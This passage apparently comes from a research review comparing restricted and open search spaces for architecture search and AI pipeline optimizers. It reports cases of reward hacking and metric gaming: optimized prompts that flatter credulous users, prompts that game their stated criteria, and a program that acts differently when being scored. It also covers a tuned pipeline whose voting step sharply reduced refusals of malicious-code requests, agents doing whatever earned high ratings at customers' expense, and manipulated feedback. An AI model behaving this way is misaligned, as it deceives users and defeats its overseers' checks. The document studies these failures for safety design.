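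Real and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search. In each cycle, it picks a few programs at random from a population, copies the best one with a small change, and discards the oldest program. On linear regression, it found acceptable programs five times as efficiently as random search, even though the researchers counted at most one success per experiment of 10,000 programs. Its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. When the data came from a small neural network, evolution rediscovered the network, while random search found no solution.

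Random sampling did much worse than evolution in AutoML-Zero, although it nearly matched the best methods in cell spaces. Good programs in AutoML-Zero are rare, but evolution can reach them step by step because some of their parts are useful by themselves.

The number of training tasks affected what kind of program evolved. With a single task, the evolved program contained the right formula with hard-coded weights. With 100 tasks, each requiring different weights, the evolved program instead learned the weights by gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. This fits the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which stored answers are enough for a few situations but a general procedure is better for many. Gradient descent searches for weights that reduce an error, so the program arguably contained an optimizer that evolved without anyone designing it.

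In a later experiment, Real and colleagues allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn and used tasks that involved distinguishing two kinds of image. The best evolved program was 84.06 per cent accurate on the final test, compared with 82.22 per cent for a simple hand-designed neural network. The list of operations did not include derivatives, but the program calculated the correct gradient from more basic operations, so leaving a technique off a whitelist does not exclude it if the remaining items can reproduce it.

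The search space still excludes some techniques. Its programs process one example at a time, for instance, so they cannot use batch normalization, which rescales values using a whole batch of examples. Other limits only make a design less likely. The space has no loops, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues suggest that adding loops or function calls could make deeper networks easier to find.

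The best program also used different weights in training and validation. It kept a running total of all its past weights. At the end of Predict it switched to this total, and at the start of Learn it switched back. Learn never ran during validation, so the program kept using the total. The trick is harmless and resembles the established technique of averaging a network's weights over time. But it made the program behave differently when it was being scored, although no operation on the list refers to training or validation. Real and colleagues had to simplify the code and test it with particular parts removed before they could explain this behavior.

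They also showed that the conditions of the search can change how often a trait evolves:

- With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way to add noise inside the network, which helps to prevent it from memorizing the data. With 800 examples, none did.
- With 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls over time. With 100 passes, 3 of 30 did.

Likewise, if an experimenter measured how often an unwanted trait appears, the result would apply only to the tasks and budget used, even if the search space stayed the same.

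### How DARTS collapsed into skip connections

A search can give a bad result even when its space is small and contains only reasonable operations. DARTS puts all the permitted operations on every connection at once, rather than trying designs one by one. It gives each operation a mixing weight and adjusts the mixing weights while it trains the network. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest mixing weight on each connection it retains.

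On some tasks, especially in long searches, most of the operations DARTS kept were skip connections. Researchers call this the collapse of DARTS. Early in a search, the convolutions have had little training, and passing information through unchanged helps the mixed network learn, so the mixing weights of the skip connections grow. But the cell performs poorly once DARTS removes the other operations, because it has few weights left to train.

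Such a cell is uncommon in the search space. If each of eight connections received one of eight operations at random, five or more would be skip connections about once in 800 draws. The search makes this collapse much more likely by favouring skip connections, even though the network has no goal. This is a simple example of metric exploitation in a space that contains only standard operations.

Some later variants prevented the collapse by limiting the number of skip connections. One of them, PDARTS, keeps only a small fixed number in the final cell, such as two, and fills the other places with different operations. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, PDARTS was the only one of the eight methods that beat random sampling on all five image datasets, while DARTS beat random sampling on four. The limit may not be the only reason for this result, since PDARTS also deepens the network in stages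 during the search.

The cap works because "skip connection" is a named operation in the search space, so a short program can count the skip connections in any finished cell and reject cells with too many. This makes the cap an exclusion rather than a preference. But it does not remove the reason the search favoured skip connections. For the same reason, the search might choose pooling, which also has no weights to train, unless the designer limits that too.

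A pipeline designer can likewise ban self-written code by removing every operator that executes code. But no node type or operator represents the trait "chooses actions for their effect on its own score", so a checker cannot count occurrences of it. Banning certain phrases from prompts would not help much, because the same instruction can be worded in countless ways. A pipeline could also acquire the trait from a combination of harmless-looking steps, just as the evolved program in AutoML-Zero came to treat training and validation differently. A designer can reliably ban a trait only if it can be defined in terms of the search space's components.

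### When a language model builds the space

By 2026, language models could construct the search spaces themselves. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, describe AgentNAS, a system that works in three phases:

1. A language model proposes up to 160 networks along with instructions for training them, and learns from the results as it goes. The best network becomes the seed.
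2. The language model turns the seed into a fixed scaffold with up to 20 slots, and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot.
3. A conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these modules.

Twenty slots with eight alternatives each would allow 8^20 ≈ 10^18 combinations, about as many as in the DARTS space. An early version with a slot for every operation had up to 10^90 combinations. Jeong and colleagues considered this far too many and switched to larger modules, much as neural architecture search researchers had earlier switched to cells.

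Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including recognizing hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting the results of chess games. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 tasks. The language model's initial design, without the conventional search, beat them on 10. These results come from one run per task. When they repeated six of the tasks with ten random seeds, the conventional search significantly improved on the initial design in three.

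They also compared evolution with random search inside the space the language model had built. Each won on three of six tasks, which suggests that strong designs are common in that space. For three of the tasks, the table compares these results with those of random draws from other spaces. One of those spaces, einspace, is much broader and builds networks from fundamental operations. In Language, the network identifies the language of a word; in CIFARTile, it counts the kinds of object in four tiled photographs; and in Chesseract, it predicts the result of a chess game.

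| Search space and method | Language, error | CIFARTile, error | Chesseract, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| einspace, one random draw | 64.74% | 74.75% | 55.17% |
| einspace, best of 1,000 random draws | 12.99% | 69.10% | 38.54% |
| DARTS space, random search | 9.88% | 9.26% | 40.84% |
| AgentNAS space, random search with up to 160 draws | 0.46% | 11.28% | 33.51% |
| AgentNAS space, evolution | 0.49% | 8.48% | 31.39% |

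A thousand draws from the broad space did worse on every task than 160 from the AgentNAS space. The DARTS space, designed for photographs, did very well on CIFARTile but had a higher error than einspace on chess. A high proportion of the designs in a narrow space are good for the tasks its designers had in mind, but the space may be a poor choice for other tasks.

This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of narrowing. The language model tested up to 160 networks before the random search began, to find the seed around which it built the space. The training instructions also differed. When Jeong and colleagues retrained the evolved designs with the einspace instructions, the CIFARTile error rose from 8.48 to 17.99 per cent, which was still less than half of the lowest published error for einspace, 37.24 per cent.

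The quality of the space also depended on which language model wrote it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, designed competitive seeds but wrote defective modules for some slots. On Language, its seed had an error of 2.44 per cent, while the best other design the search found had an error of 52.88 per cent. The defective modules had passed the validation check that every module must pass before the search starts, so a module can meet its slot's requirements and still be defective.

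A language model can also leave useful options out of the search space. On Darcy Flow, a task about how fluids move through porous material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the same type of network, and the same evolutionary algorithm searched both spaces. All of Sonnet's alternatives for the main layers kept the same central operation, and the search found no improvement. Opus included a lighter version of that operation, and the search chose this better design, which Sonnet's space did not contain.

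Jeong and colleagues enforced one further limit with a program instead of relying on the language model. For three tasks, they set a maximum number of weights, stated it in the prompts, and had the system reject any larger network before training. On two of the three tasks, the restricted search found a better network than the unrestricted search. With less capacity, the designs relied more on processing suited to the task, such as taking the logarithm of pixel values to detect cosmic rays in telescope images.

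Some limits are harder to check in AgentNAS, such as a cap on skip connections. The DARTS space lists the skip connection as a separate choice, but in AgentNAS it can be inside a module's code, and the search handles only whole modules. A designer would need to analyse that code to apply the cap. Using larger parts makes the space quicker to search, but the list of choices shows fewer of its properties.

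### Networks that only label images

Researchers narrowed these search spaces to improve accuracy and reduce computation, and they measured accuracy. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that narrowing can increase the share of designs that score well. The researchers did not measure unwanted traits that the score doesn't reflect. A study of goal-pursuing pipelines would have to measure such a trait separately.

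The parts of an image network also have much less freedom than the modules of a pipeline. A convolution always computes a weighted sum, whatever image it receives. Every finished network in NAS-Bench-101 takes an image and produces scores for ten classes, whatever the design of its cell. None of the 10^35 networks in the NASNet space can send an email or run a command. A language model can follow instructions from its prompt or from the text it reads, so the same pipeline can carry out very different plans without any change to its modules or connections.

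The 625 customer-support pipelines would come closest to NAS-Bench-101 if every prompt stayed fixed. Even then, a new customer message could cause behaviour that a complete table of their test results did not record.

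## How much performance the restrictions cost

If a restriction makes pipelines much worse, the people who run the optimizer will be tempted to remove it, regardless of its safety benefits. Few published studies test the same optimizer with and without a restriction. Most compare optimizers from different groups, and these optimizers usually differ in more than the size of their search spaces.

### Prompts alone against open code

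In an early comparison from 2024, Hu and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search, which writes whole pipelines as code, against OPRO, an optimizer that changes only the prompt. They ran Meta Agent Search for 30 rounds on each of four tests. GPT-3.5 answered the questions in both cases.

| Test | Prompt-only search | Search over code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| Math | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
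| Questions from many subjects | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The first two gaps are large, but the last two are within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge, which no arrangement of calls could supply.

In math, some of the advantage clearly came from the topology. A hand-designed debate between several model calls scored 39.0 without any search, higher than the optimized prompt. But a search over code can also add model calls, so part of its gain may come from extra computation. In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured about 11,000 tokens per question for a Meta Agent Search pipeline and about 4,600 for a vote among nine answers.

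These gaps are weak evidence about current models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning scored 34.9 per cent in Hu and colleagues' tests, and the best pipeline they transferred from another math test scored 69.5. When Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow later that year, GPT-4o-mini scored 92.4 per cent with step-by-step reasoning alone, so a better model had removed most of the need for an elaborate pipeline on such problems.

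### Narrower spaces that beat open code

Zhang and colleagues compared AFlow, which has a list of ready-made operators, with Meta Agent Search, whose search is open. Both used the same proposing and answering models, but AFlow ran for 20 rounds and Meta Agent Search for 30. Over six tests, AFlow averaged 80.3 and Meta Agent Search 67.2, which was worse than the 72.8 averaged by a single model call with no pipeline.

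It is unclear how much of this result comes from the narrower space. AFlow also used a different search method, which organizes earlier attempts as a tree, and ran every candidate five times to get a more reliable score. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute Meta Agent Search's weak results to its search algorithm. When they removed AFlow's operators, its score on GSM8K fell only from 93.5 to 93.1 per cent. That test leaves little room for a difference, since a single call scored 92.7. But without the operators, AFlow's search also produced something like the missing voting operator on its own, so the list of operators mainly shortened the search.

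*AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) capped every search at 60 evaluated agents. AgentSquare, which swaps modules within a fixed loop, beat Meta Agent Search on all seven benchmarks, averaging 0.563 against 0.496. The margin ranged from about one point on math and science tasks to 13 on simulated household tasks. Three of the *AgentSwift* researchers had also worked on AgentSquare, which may have helped them run it well.

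AgentSwift reports an average of 0.618 for its own system, which searches a space containing those of both AgentSquare and AFlow. The widest of the three spaces therefore had the highest average, but AgentSwift also used a small model, trained on 220 scored agents, to predict how well a candidate would do before running it. Without this model, the search improved much more slowly. A wide space may need a predictor like this for its extra designs to improve results.

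### Prompts and topology, measured separately

Zhou and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of different parts of the search space. Their optimizer, MASS, works in stages, and they recorded Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score on eight tasks after each stage.

| Stage | What the optimizer changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, before tuning | Nothing | 63.5 |
| Single agent, after tuning | Text | 67.4 |
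| Best small block of agents | Text, and the choice of block | 74.6 |
| Best combination of blocks | Topology | 77.6 |
| Final tuning | Text | 78.4 |

If a designer had frozen the single agent and tuned only its text, the pipeline would have gained about 4 of the possible 15 points. But every pipeline MASS returns also has a fixed topology, and a designer who had started from that topology could have reached roughly the same score by tuning text alone. How much performance a designer loses by freezing a topology therefore depends mostly on how good that topology is.

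The loss in performance also depends on the task. On a set of competition math problems, tuning the single agent's prompt raised the score from 62 to 79, and all the later stages together added only 5 points. On a set of Python exercises, the same tuning lowered the score from 69 to 67, while the finished pipeline reached 86.5. That pipeline runs its code against test cases and revises it, as do the finished pipelines for the other two coding tasks. So on coding tasks, a designer who removes the code interpreter to make a whitelist easier to reason about may lose a lot of performance.

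MASS itself searches a small space. For the question-answering tasks, it chooses one of five settings, such as the number of debate rounds or parallel agents, for each of four blocks. That gives 625 combinations, as in the customer-support example, though a cap of ten agents rules some out. The blocks always run in the same order.

MASS then narrows this space further. It divides each block's score by that of the tuned single agent and gives blocks with higher ratios a higher chance of selection. A block that improves the score by 3 per cent gets about 1.8 times the weight of one that leaves it unchanged. MASS redraws the list of permitted blocks for each candidate, so weak blocks appear rarely but are never permanently excluded. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, only debate helped, and the topology search did worse when Zhou and colleagues switched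 off this pruning.

In the main comparison, MASS averaged 78.8 and Meta Agent Search 69.7, with similar search costs of about five dollars each. Zhou and colleagues report that Meta Agent Search kept proposing complicated topologies without improving the prompts inside them. Meta Agent Search writes open-ended code, which can express everything MASS builds, so its lower score came from how it used its search budget. AFlow was competitive on several tasks and beat MASS on one, but it ran out of time on two coding tasks because its pipelines got stuck in infinite loops. MASS connects its blocks in a fixed order, so the connections between them can't create such loops.

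### More freedom or more feedback

Meta-Harness, published in March 2026, appears to be strong evidence for wide search spaces. Lee and colleagues compared it with several text optimizers on learning to classify texts from examples, giving every method the same proposing model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same number of evaluations. The table shows the accuracy of each method's best candidate on the data used for the search, and includes two versions of Meta-Harness with reduced feedback.

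| Method | What the proposer learns from earlier attempts | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Written reflections on the runs | 40.2% |
| Independent samples | Nothing | 44.2% |
| OpenEvolve | Earlier programs and their scores | 43.3% |
| TTT-Discover | Part of an earlier solution | 45.6% |
| Meta-Harness, scores only | Code and scores | 41.3% |
| Meta-Harness, with summaries | Code, scores and summaries of the runs | 38.7% |
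| Meta-Harness, complete | Code, scores and full records of the runs | 56.7% |

Meta-Harness lost its whole advantage when its proposer could still rewrite all the code but could no longer read the full records. Its best result then fell below that of independent samples, which use no feedback. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in their largest setting produces up to 10 million tokens of records, while the earlier optimizers they list work with 2,000 to 26,000.

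The rival optimizers also proposed harnesses, the code around the model, so this experiment is better evidence about how to search than about how much a pipeline optimizer should be free to change. Giving a prompt-only search the full 10 million tokens of records might help it nearly as much as it helped the harness search, but it would take another experiment to find out.

Comparisons with hand-written harnesses don't measure how much the restrictions reduce performance either, because engineers can write any code they like. On the held-out classification data, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6 per cent, and the best hand-written one scored 40.9 per cent. Most of that gain came from one of the three datasets, where the task is to predict criminal charges from case descriptions.

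On 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench-2, Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 per cent. That is one or two tasks more than Terminus-KIRA, the hand-written harness that the search started from, which scored 74.7 per cent. Another hand-written system had a reported score of 81.8 per cent, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the system's public code. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

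### A text search with a bad start

An optimizer that changes only text depends heavily on its starting text. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K from a defective prompt, and the search lowered accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent.

The text-only restriction does not seem to explain this result, because Liu and colleagues' own optimizer, VISTA, also changes only prompts and reached 87.57 per cent from the same start. GEPA kept refining a prompt it should have abandoned. VISTA tests several explanations for the failures in parallel before choosing a rewrite, and it sometimes restarts from a random point.

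GEPA does not always fail from a poor start. In *ESPO* (2026), a paper on another prompt optimizer, GEPA started from a deliberately weak prompt with an average accuracy of 31.12 per cent and reached 70.91. The paper's own optimizer reached 74.67. An older method, which only adds worked examples to the prompt, ended at 29.65, slightly below where it began. Trying several starting prompts as a precaution would take little compute and would not require giving the optimizer access to the code.

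### Equal budgets in late 2026

Several papers from the second half of 2026 control the budget, but most change something else along with the width of the search space. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code could edit prompts, code and tools. They beat the strongest published method on all five benchmarks at budgets of $5, $10 and $25. But coding agents also search differently, so the wider space may not explain the gain. Increasing the budget made little difference. The $25 runs beat the $5 runs in only two thirds of cases, by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

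*ADIAS* compares optimizers with search spaces of three widths. One optimizer edits only a document of written skills, another edits predefined components, and three, including ADIAS itself, can edit all the code. All get ten rounds and the same number of test runs, but they keep different records of what they have tried. Removing ADIAS's running list of unresolved failures, or no longer using it to plan changes, lowered performance by up to 40.7 per cent, even though the optimizer could still edit all the code. The differences in record-keeping could therefore easily hide the effect of width.

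*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) has a similar problem. Its optimizer did worse when it could rewrite the whole program instead of making small local edits, but the same change also removed the function-by-function records that showed it where to edit, and each version had only one run. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) strictly fixes the evaluation budget, but it compares the models that propose changes, not the range of changes they can make.

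*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied narrowing a search that covers only text. The study divided an agent's prompt into four slots (role, strategy, format rules and rules for controlling its own behaviour) and tested the agent on 134 simulated household tasks. Splitting a budget of 64 runs evenly gave each slot 16, too few for the optimizer to accept any change, so it returned the original prompt. That prompt scored 65.7 per cent this time and 64.2 per cent the time before, so a difference of that size is evidently noise.

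When the optimizer could change only the control slot, it scored 76.1 per cent with half the budget. The slot was chosen because of that same result, so a second search using all 64 runs is a fairer test. It scored 72.4 per cent, which is promising but not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On an online shopping benchmark, changing only the control slot did not help. Freezing most of a prompt can therefore improve a search with a small budget, provided the designer already knows which part to leave open.

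*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of how the width of the search space affects performance. Its agents spend hours making real software projects run faster without changing what the software does. Partway through, an agent can pause, review what has gone wrong, and rewrite the code around its own model. On 14 tasks, agents that could rewrite all of this code made the projects 1.584 times as fast, while agents that could rewrite only predefined parts of it made them 1.349 times as fast, at a similar cost. The restricted agents therefore achieved about 60 per cent of the unrestricted agents' improvement.

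Fourteen tasks is a small sample, and freedom to edit did not always help. The main experiment used 50 other tasks. Agents whose harness never changed reached a speedup of 1.44. The speedup was 1.28 when an optimizer had revised the harness beforehand on training tasks, and 1.70 when agents could revise their own harness during the task.

None of these experiments adds a fixed topology, a whitelist, typed signatures and text-only tuning one at a time to the same optimizer, so they do not show how much each restriction reduces performance on its own. But the gap between 1.349 and 1.584 means that software from the restricted agents would take roughly 17 per cent longer to run, which would give a company with a large computing bill a clear reason to lift the restriction.

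## Unwanted behaviour found inside narrow search spaces

Researchers have found unwanted behaviour even when the optimizer could change only a prompt, or could only combine steps from a fixed list. Each case shows that the restriction does not exclude that behaviour. This matters because a company might accept a slower or less accurate pipeline if the restrictions kept unwanted behaviour out. Most of the cases are fairly mild, though, and involve no goal.

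### Exploits in plain English

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable metrics. GEPA could rewrite only a single model's system prompt, a very narrow search space. For comparison, they trained models on the same metrics with reinforcement learning (RL), which changes a model's weights to raise its score.

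| Setting | Task | How to exploit the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from a standard test | Half of the questions include a hint at a wrong answer, and the metric rewards following it |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative ideas | The metric rewards agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically in the past |
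| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticize the links | The grader reads the criticism and may reject a link because of it, so it pays to admit no flaws |

GEPA found prompts that led to frequent exploitation in all three settings. In Targeted Sycophancy, one prompt told the model to look through its memory of the user and classify them as a "skeptic", who consults professionals or checks facts, or a "believer", who acts on advice without review. The model should tell skeptics that there is no scientific evidence for their suspicion, and tell believers that they are right. The prompt's sample replies about household tiles that track people recommend a mental health professional to the skeptic and signal-blocking pouches to the believer.

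Anyone who reads this prompt can see what is wrong with it. To check whether that is typical, Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with the reasoning of RL-trained models that exploited the metric about as often. "A significant majority" of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it. In all three settings, the RL-trained models mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, the RL-trained models only sometimes mentioned that they didn't believe the user's delusions, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

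Biddulph and Carroll's choice of tasks favoured the prompts, because a model can exploit the metric in these tasks without reasoning about it first. Cheating on a coding task usually takes some planning, so it is more likely to show up in the model's reasoning.

A later paper, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), also found that training on a flawed metric makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In three tasks, it compared models trained on a flawed metric with control models trained on the intended one. Its proposed remedy resembles prompt optimization. A language model reads answers with different scores and proposes descriptions of what the metric rewards. The researchers keep a description if it raises an untrained model's score, then include it in the model's input during training.

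### Deleting the exploit

An engineer can edit a prompt much more easily than a strategy stored in a network's weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete only the passages in each prompt that described exploitation. The score on the flawed metric generally fell, while performance on the intended task improved and exploitation became less frequent. The remaining text evidently contained some useful advice, such as how to structure an answer.

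Reading the prompt is also less work than monitoring the model's reasoning. If the customer-support pipeline handles 10,000 messages a day, a monitor has to check the reasoning for each one, and a strategy for rare messages may not appear for months. The prompt is a single document that an engineer can read before the pipeline goes into use. The prompt can also reveal faults in the metric. If an optimized prompt includes an instruction to follow hints, the designers know to remove the hints from their data.

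But deletion did not always work completely. In a few cases, the edited prompt still caused some exploitation, although less than before. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* gives these examples of what the deletions missed:

- A prompt can include examples of the exploit without explaining it.
- In the multiple-choice setting, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. A line that called the model a "logic engine" for interacting with such a script made it copy the script's answer more often.
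- In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably spot such passages by looking for anything odd. The jargon instruction looks odd in advice for talking to worried people, but it would be easy to miss in a prompt for a technical help desk.

A more serious problem is that the optimizer isn't rewarded for writing down what the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any tuning. Skipping it already helped the score, so the optimized prompt did not necessarily mention it. Biddulph and Carroll had to demand criticism more forcefully before they could study the exploit. A clean prompt is therefore evidence only about what the search added, not about unwanted behaviour the model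 may already have had.

Text-only tuning was also weaker than RL. In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as well as the RL-trained model. Showing GEPA sample answers from that model, even without its reasoning, closed part of the gap. This weakness may be a safety benefit if the strategies that GEPA misses are exploits, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer RL.

### When the prompt is hard to read

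GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unintelligible one, and they don't expect any unless someone trains the proposing model to write that way. Other methods search directly for strings of tokens that produce a given answer. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesPrompt* that methods that only maximize the answer's likelihood consistently produce unintelligible strings. Their method also favours natural text, and it finds prompts that are effective and readable.

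*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows how much one method's results can vary between runs. It used text optimization to find prompts that describe a trait hidden in training data. In one test, where the trait was extreme flattery, one run on a small model produced a clear instruction to agree with everything the user says. Another run on the same model produced a request for mean replies, followed by a passage of Chinese about formatting. An engineer who saw only the second prompt would not have learned about the flattery.

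A clear final prompt can come from a search that is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe GEPA's path from one prompt to the next as uninterpretable because the optimizer does not label the problem each rewrite is supposed to fix. An engineer can see that a line was added without knowing which failure it was meant to address. To benefit from readable text, a designer must therefore choose the search method carefully as well as limit what it can change.

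### Prompts that game their criteria

Biddulph and Carroll's metrics were exploitable by design, so their results don't show how often ordinary ones are exploited. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) measured this for two prompt optimizers. It used 148 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each prompt at least once in 20 tries. The optimizers rewrote the prompts to make GPT-4o's answers pass.

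Some rewrites changed the task. TextGrad, a widely used optimizer, turned a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. Other rewrites tightened a limit, for example from 300 words to 200, or forbade words that the original allowed.

| Optimizer | Prompts judged to game their criteria | Prompts whose answers passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
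| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

The rates of gaming are based on judgments by GPT-4.1. It also flagged 12.8 per cent of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the absolute rates may be too high. The difference between TextGrad and PrefPO is more reliable, although PrefPO is the researchers' own optimizer and no human judges checked the result.

Both optimizers could change only text and used GPT-5 to write their proposals, but one gamed its criteria more than twice as often as the other. How often gaming occurs therefore depends heavily on how the search works. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO does better because it compares two candidates at a time and rewrites only the loser, which gives bad changes less chance to build up.

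The gaming is mild. A text of exactly 65 sentences satisfies a request for at least 50, though requiring that number limits the writer for no good reason. But it is harder to detect than the sycophancy exploit. Distyl AI, the company behind PrefPO, warns that gamed prompts look reasonable. A request for 65 sentences looks wrong only next to the original request, so an engineer should compare the optimized prompt with the original. That takes longer with TextGrad, whose prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, versus 4.7 times for PrefPO.

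An outsider may also try to influence the search. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that prompt optimizers are far more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated queries. Tampering with the feedback raised attack success rates by up to 48 percentage points. A small corruption can spread because each round of the search builds on earlier ones. A simple defence reduced one such increase from 23 points to 7. Restricting the optimizer to text gives little protection, because the proposing model reads the feedback and can put information from it directly into the prompt.

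### How a voting step weakened refusals

In these prompt experiments, the optimizer raised the score in ways the designers didn't want, but a search can also do damage while raising the score legitimately. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues used AFlow, which combines listed operators with code, to tune a pipeline for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The search started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and raised accuracy on the validation exercises from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent over 20 rounds.

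They then gave the original pipeline and the tuned one 160 requests for malicious code. Nothing in the metric had concerned such requests.

| Pipeline | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36.3% (58 of 160) | 54.4% (87) |
| After tuning | 5.6% (9) | 83.1% (133) |
| After tuning, with an added safety instruction | 13.1% (21) | 77.5% (124) |

In the tuned pipeline, which looks harmless, the model writes three answers independently and an ensemble step picks the most consistent one. Shao and colleagues examined the step's choices and found that it tended to pick more detailed answers, which would be sensible on an ordinary programming exercise. But in one case, it chose an answer containing the full communication with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate it.

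Making three attempts at each request can make refusals rare. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, and the ensemble refuses only when all three attempts do, the pipeline would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8 per cent of requests, close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. If the ensemble followed the majority instead, it would refuse about 30 per cent. The close match between 4.8 per cent and the measured rate may be partly luck, though. The model ran at a low temperature, so its three answers to a request were probably quite similar, and the search may also have changed the prompts.

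The safety instruction, which told the ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions, recovered 12 of the 49 lost refusals. Successful attacks fell by only 9, which could be chance. If the ensemble step always chose a refusal when one was available, the pipeline would refuse at least as often as a single attempt. Since the pipeline still refused far less often than before tuning, either the ensemble step kept choosing other answers over refusals or the individual attempts had become less likely to be refusals.

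Shao and colleagues call this kind of repair a patch, because people can add it only after finding the weak step. A whitelist could help because, if it includes the ensemble step, a designer can add the safety instruction to that step before the search begins. In a search over open code, the optimizer might write its own voting step without the instruction.

This was one search with one model, so it can't show how often AFlow produces such pipelines. The model was also weak at refusing to begin with. In another of the study's experiments, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4 per cent of the same requests. By the same arithmetic, three attempts would lower that only to 98.2 per cent.

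The experiment also lacks two comparisons. It didn't test a three-answer ensemble written by hand, which might have weakened refusals just as much, and in that case the search would not be to blame. It also didn't include a run in a wider search space, so we can't tell whether AFlow's list of operators made the damage smaller or larger. The result does show that limiting a search to ordinary operators doesn't guarantee that a pipeline's refusals stay intact.

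An engineer could read every line of this pipeline, but no line describes the harm, because it comes from how the steps work together. Biddulph and Carroll expect optimizing the code around a model to have interpretability benefits similar to those of optimizing prompts, but this example shows their limits.

### Notes, ratings and home-made tools

AFlow freezes the model's weights, but the model still refused fewer malicious requests. Shao and colleagues examined two coding models that had retrained themselves on programming tasks they had invented. The models' refusal rates on the same requests fell from 31.3 to 0.6 per cent and from 32.5 to 5.0 per cent, although the invented tasks contained nothing harmful. These models differ from the one used with AFlow, but their drops are about as large.

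Adding text to the prompt weakened refusals too. The agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarized strategies from three rounds of software-repair tasks. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. A reminder to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent. The experiment resembles prompt optimization because only the prompt text changed. But Shao and colleagues did not report a test with harmless notes of the same length, so the strategies themselves may not have been the cause.

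Another experiment gave agents a memory of past actions and the satisfaction ratings they had received. The researchers wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agents often did whatever had earned high ratings, even when it hurt the customer or the company. One service agent answered a question about the exchange policy by issuing a refund. When a user had been shot, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In one run, the judge rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as unsafe. Without the memory, no model gave an unsafe response.

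Such a habit can start suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents with no whitelist of tools. The instructions encouraged the agents to create their own. Each agent first did a harmless task, then a similar one that involved a security risk. For instance, it might write a tool to unpack an archive, then use that tool on an archive that could contain a malicious file path. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o.

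This figure is not comparable with AFlow's 83.1 per cent because the tests are entirely different. In 34.5 per cent of all cases, the new tool itself had a vulnerability, and a whitelist of well-tested tools could have prevented many of these failures. In the remaining failures, 31 per cent of cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for example by leaving out a security check, and a whitelist would not have prevented this.

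A whitelist offers more protection against malicious tools from outside, because it stops the agent from adding any new tools. Shao and colleagues hid harmful code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3 per cent of them. Even when explicitly told to check for safety, it refused only 69 per cent.

### How close the findings come to a goal

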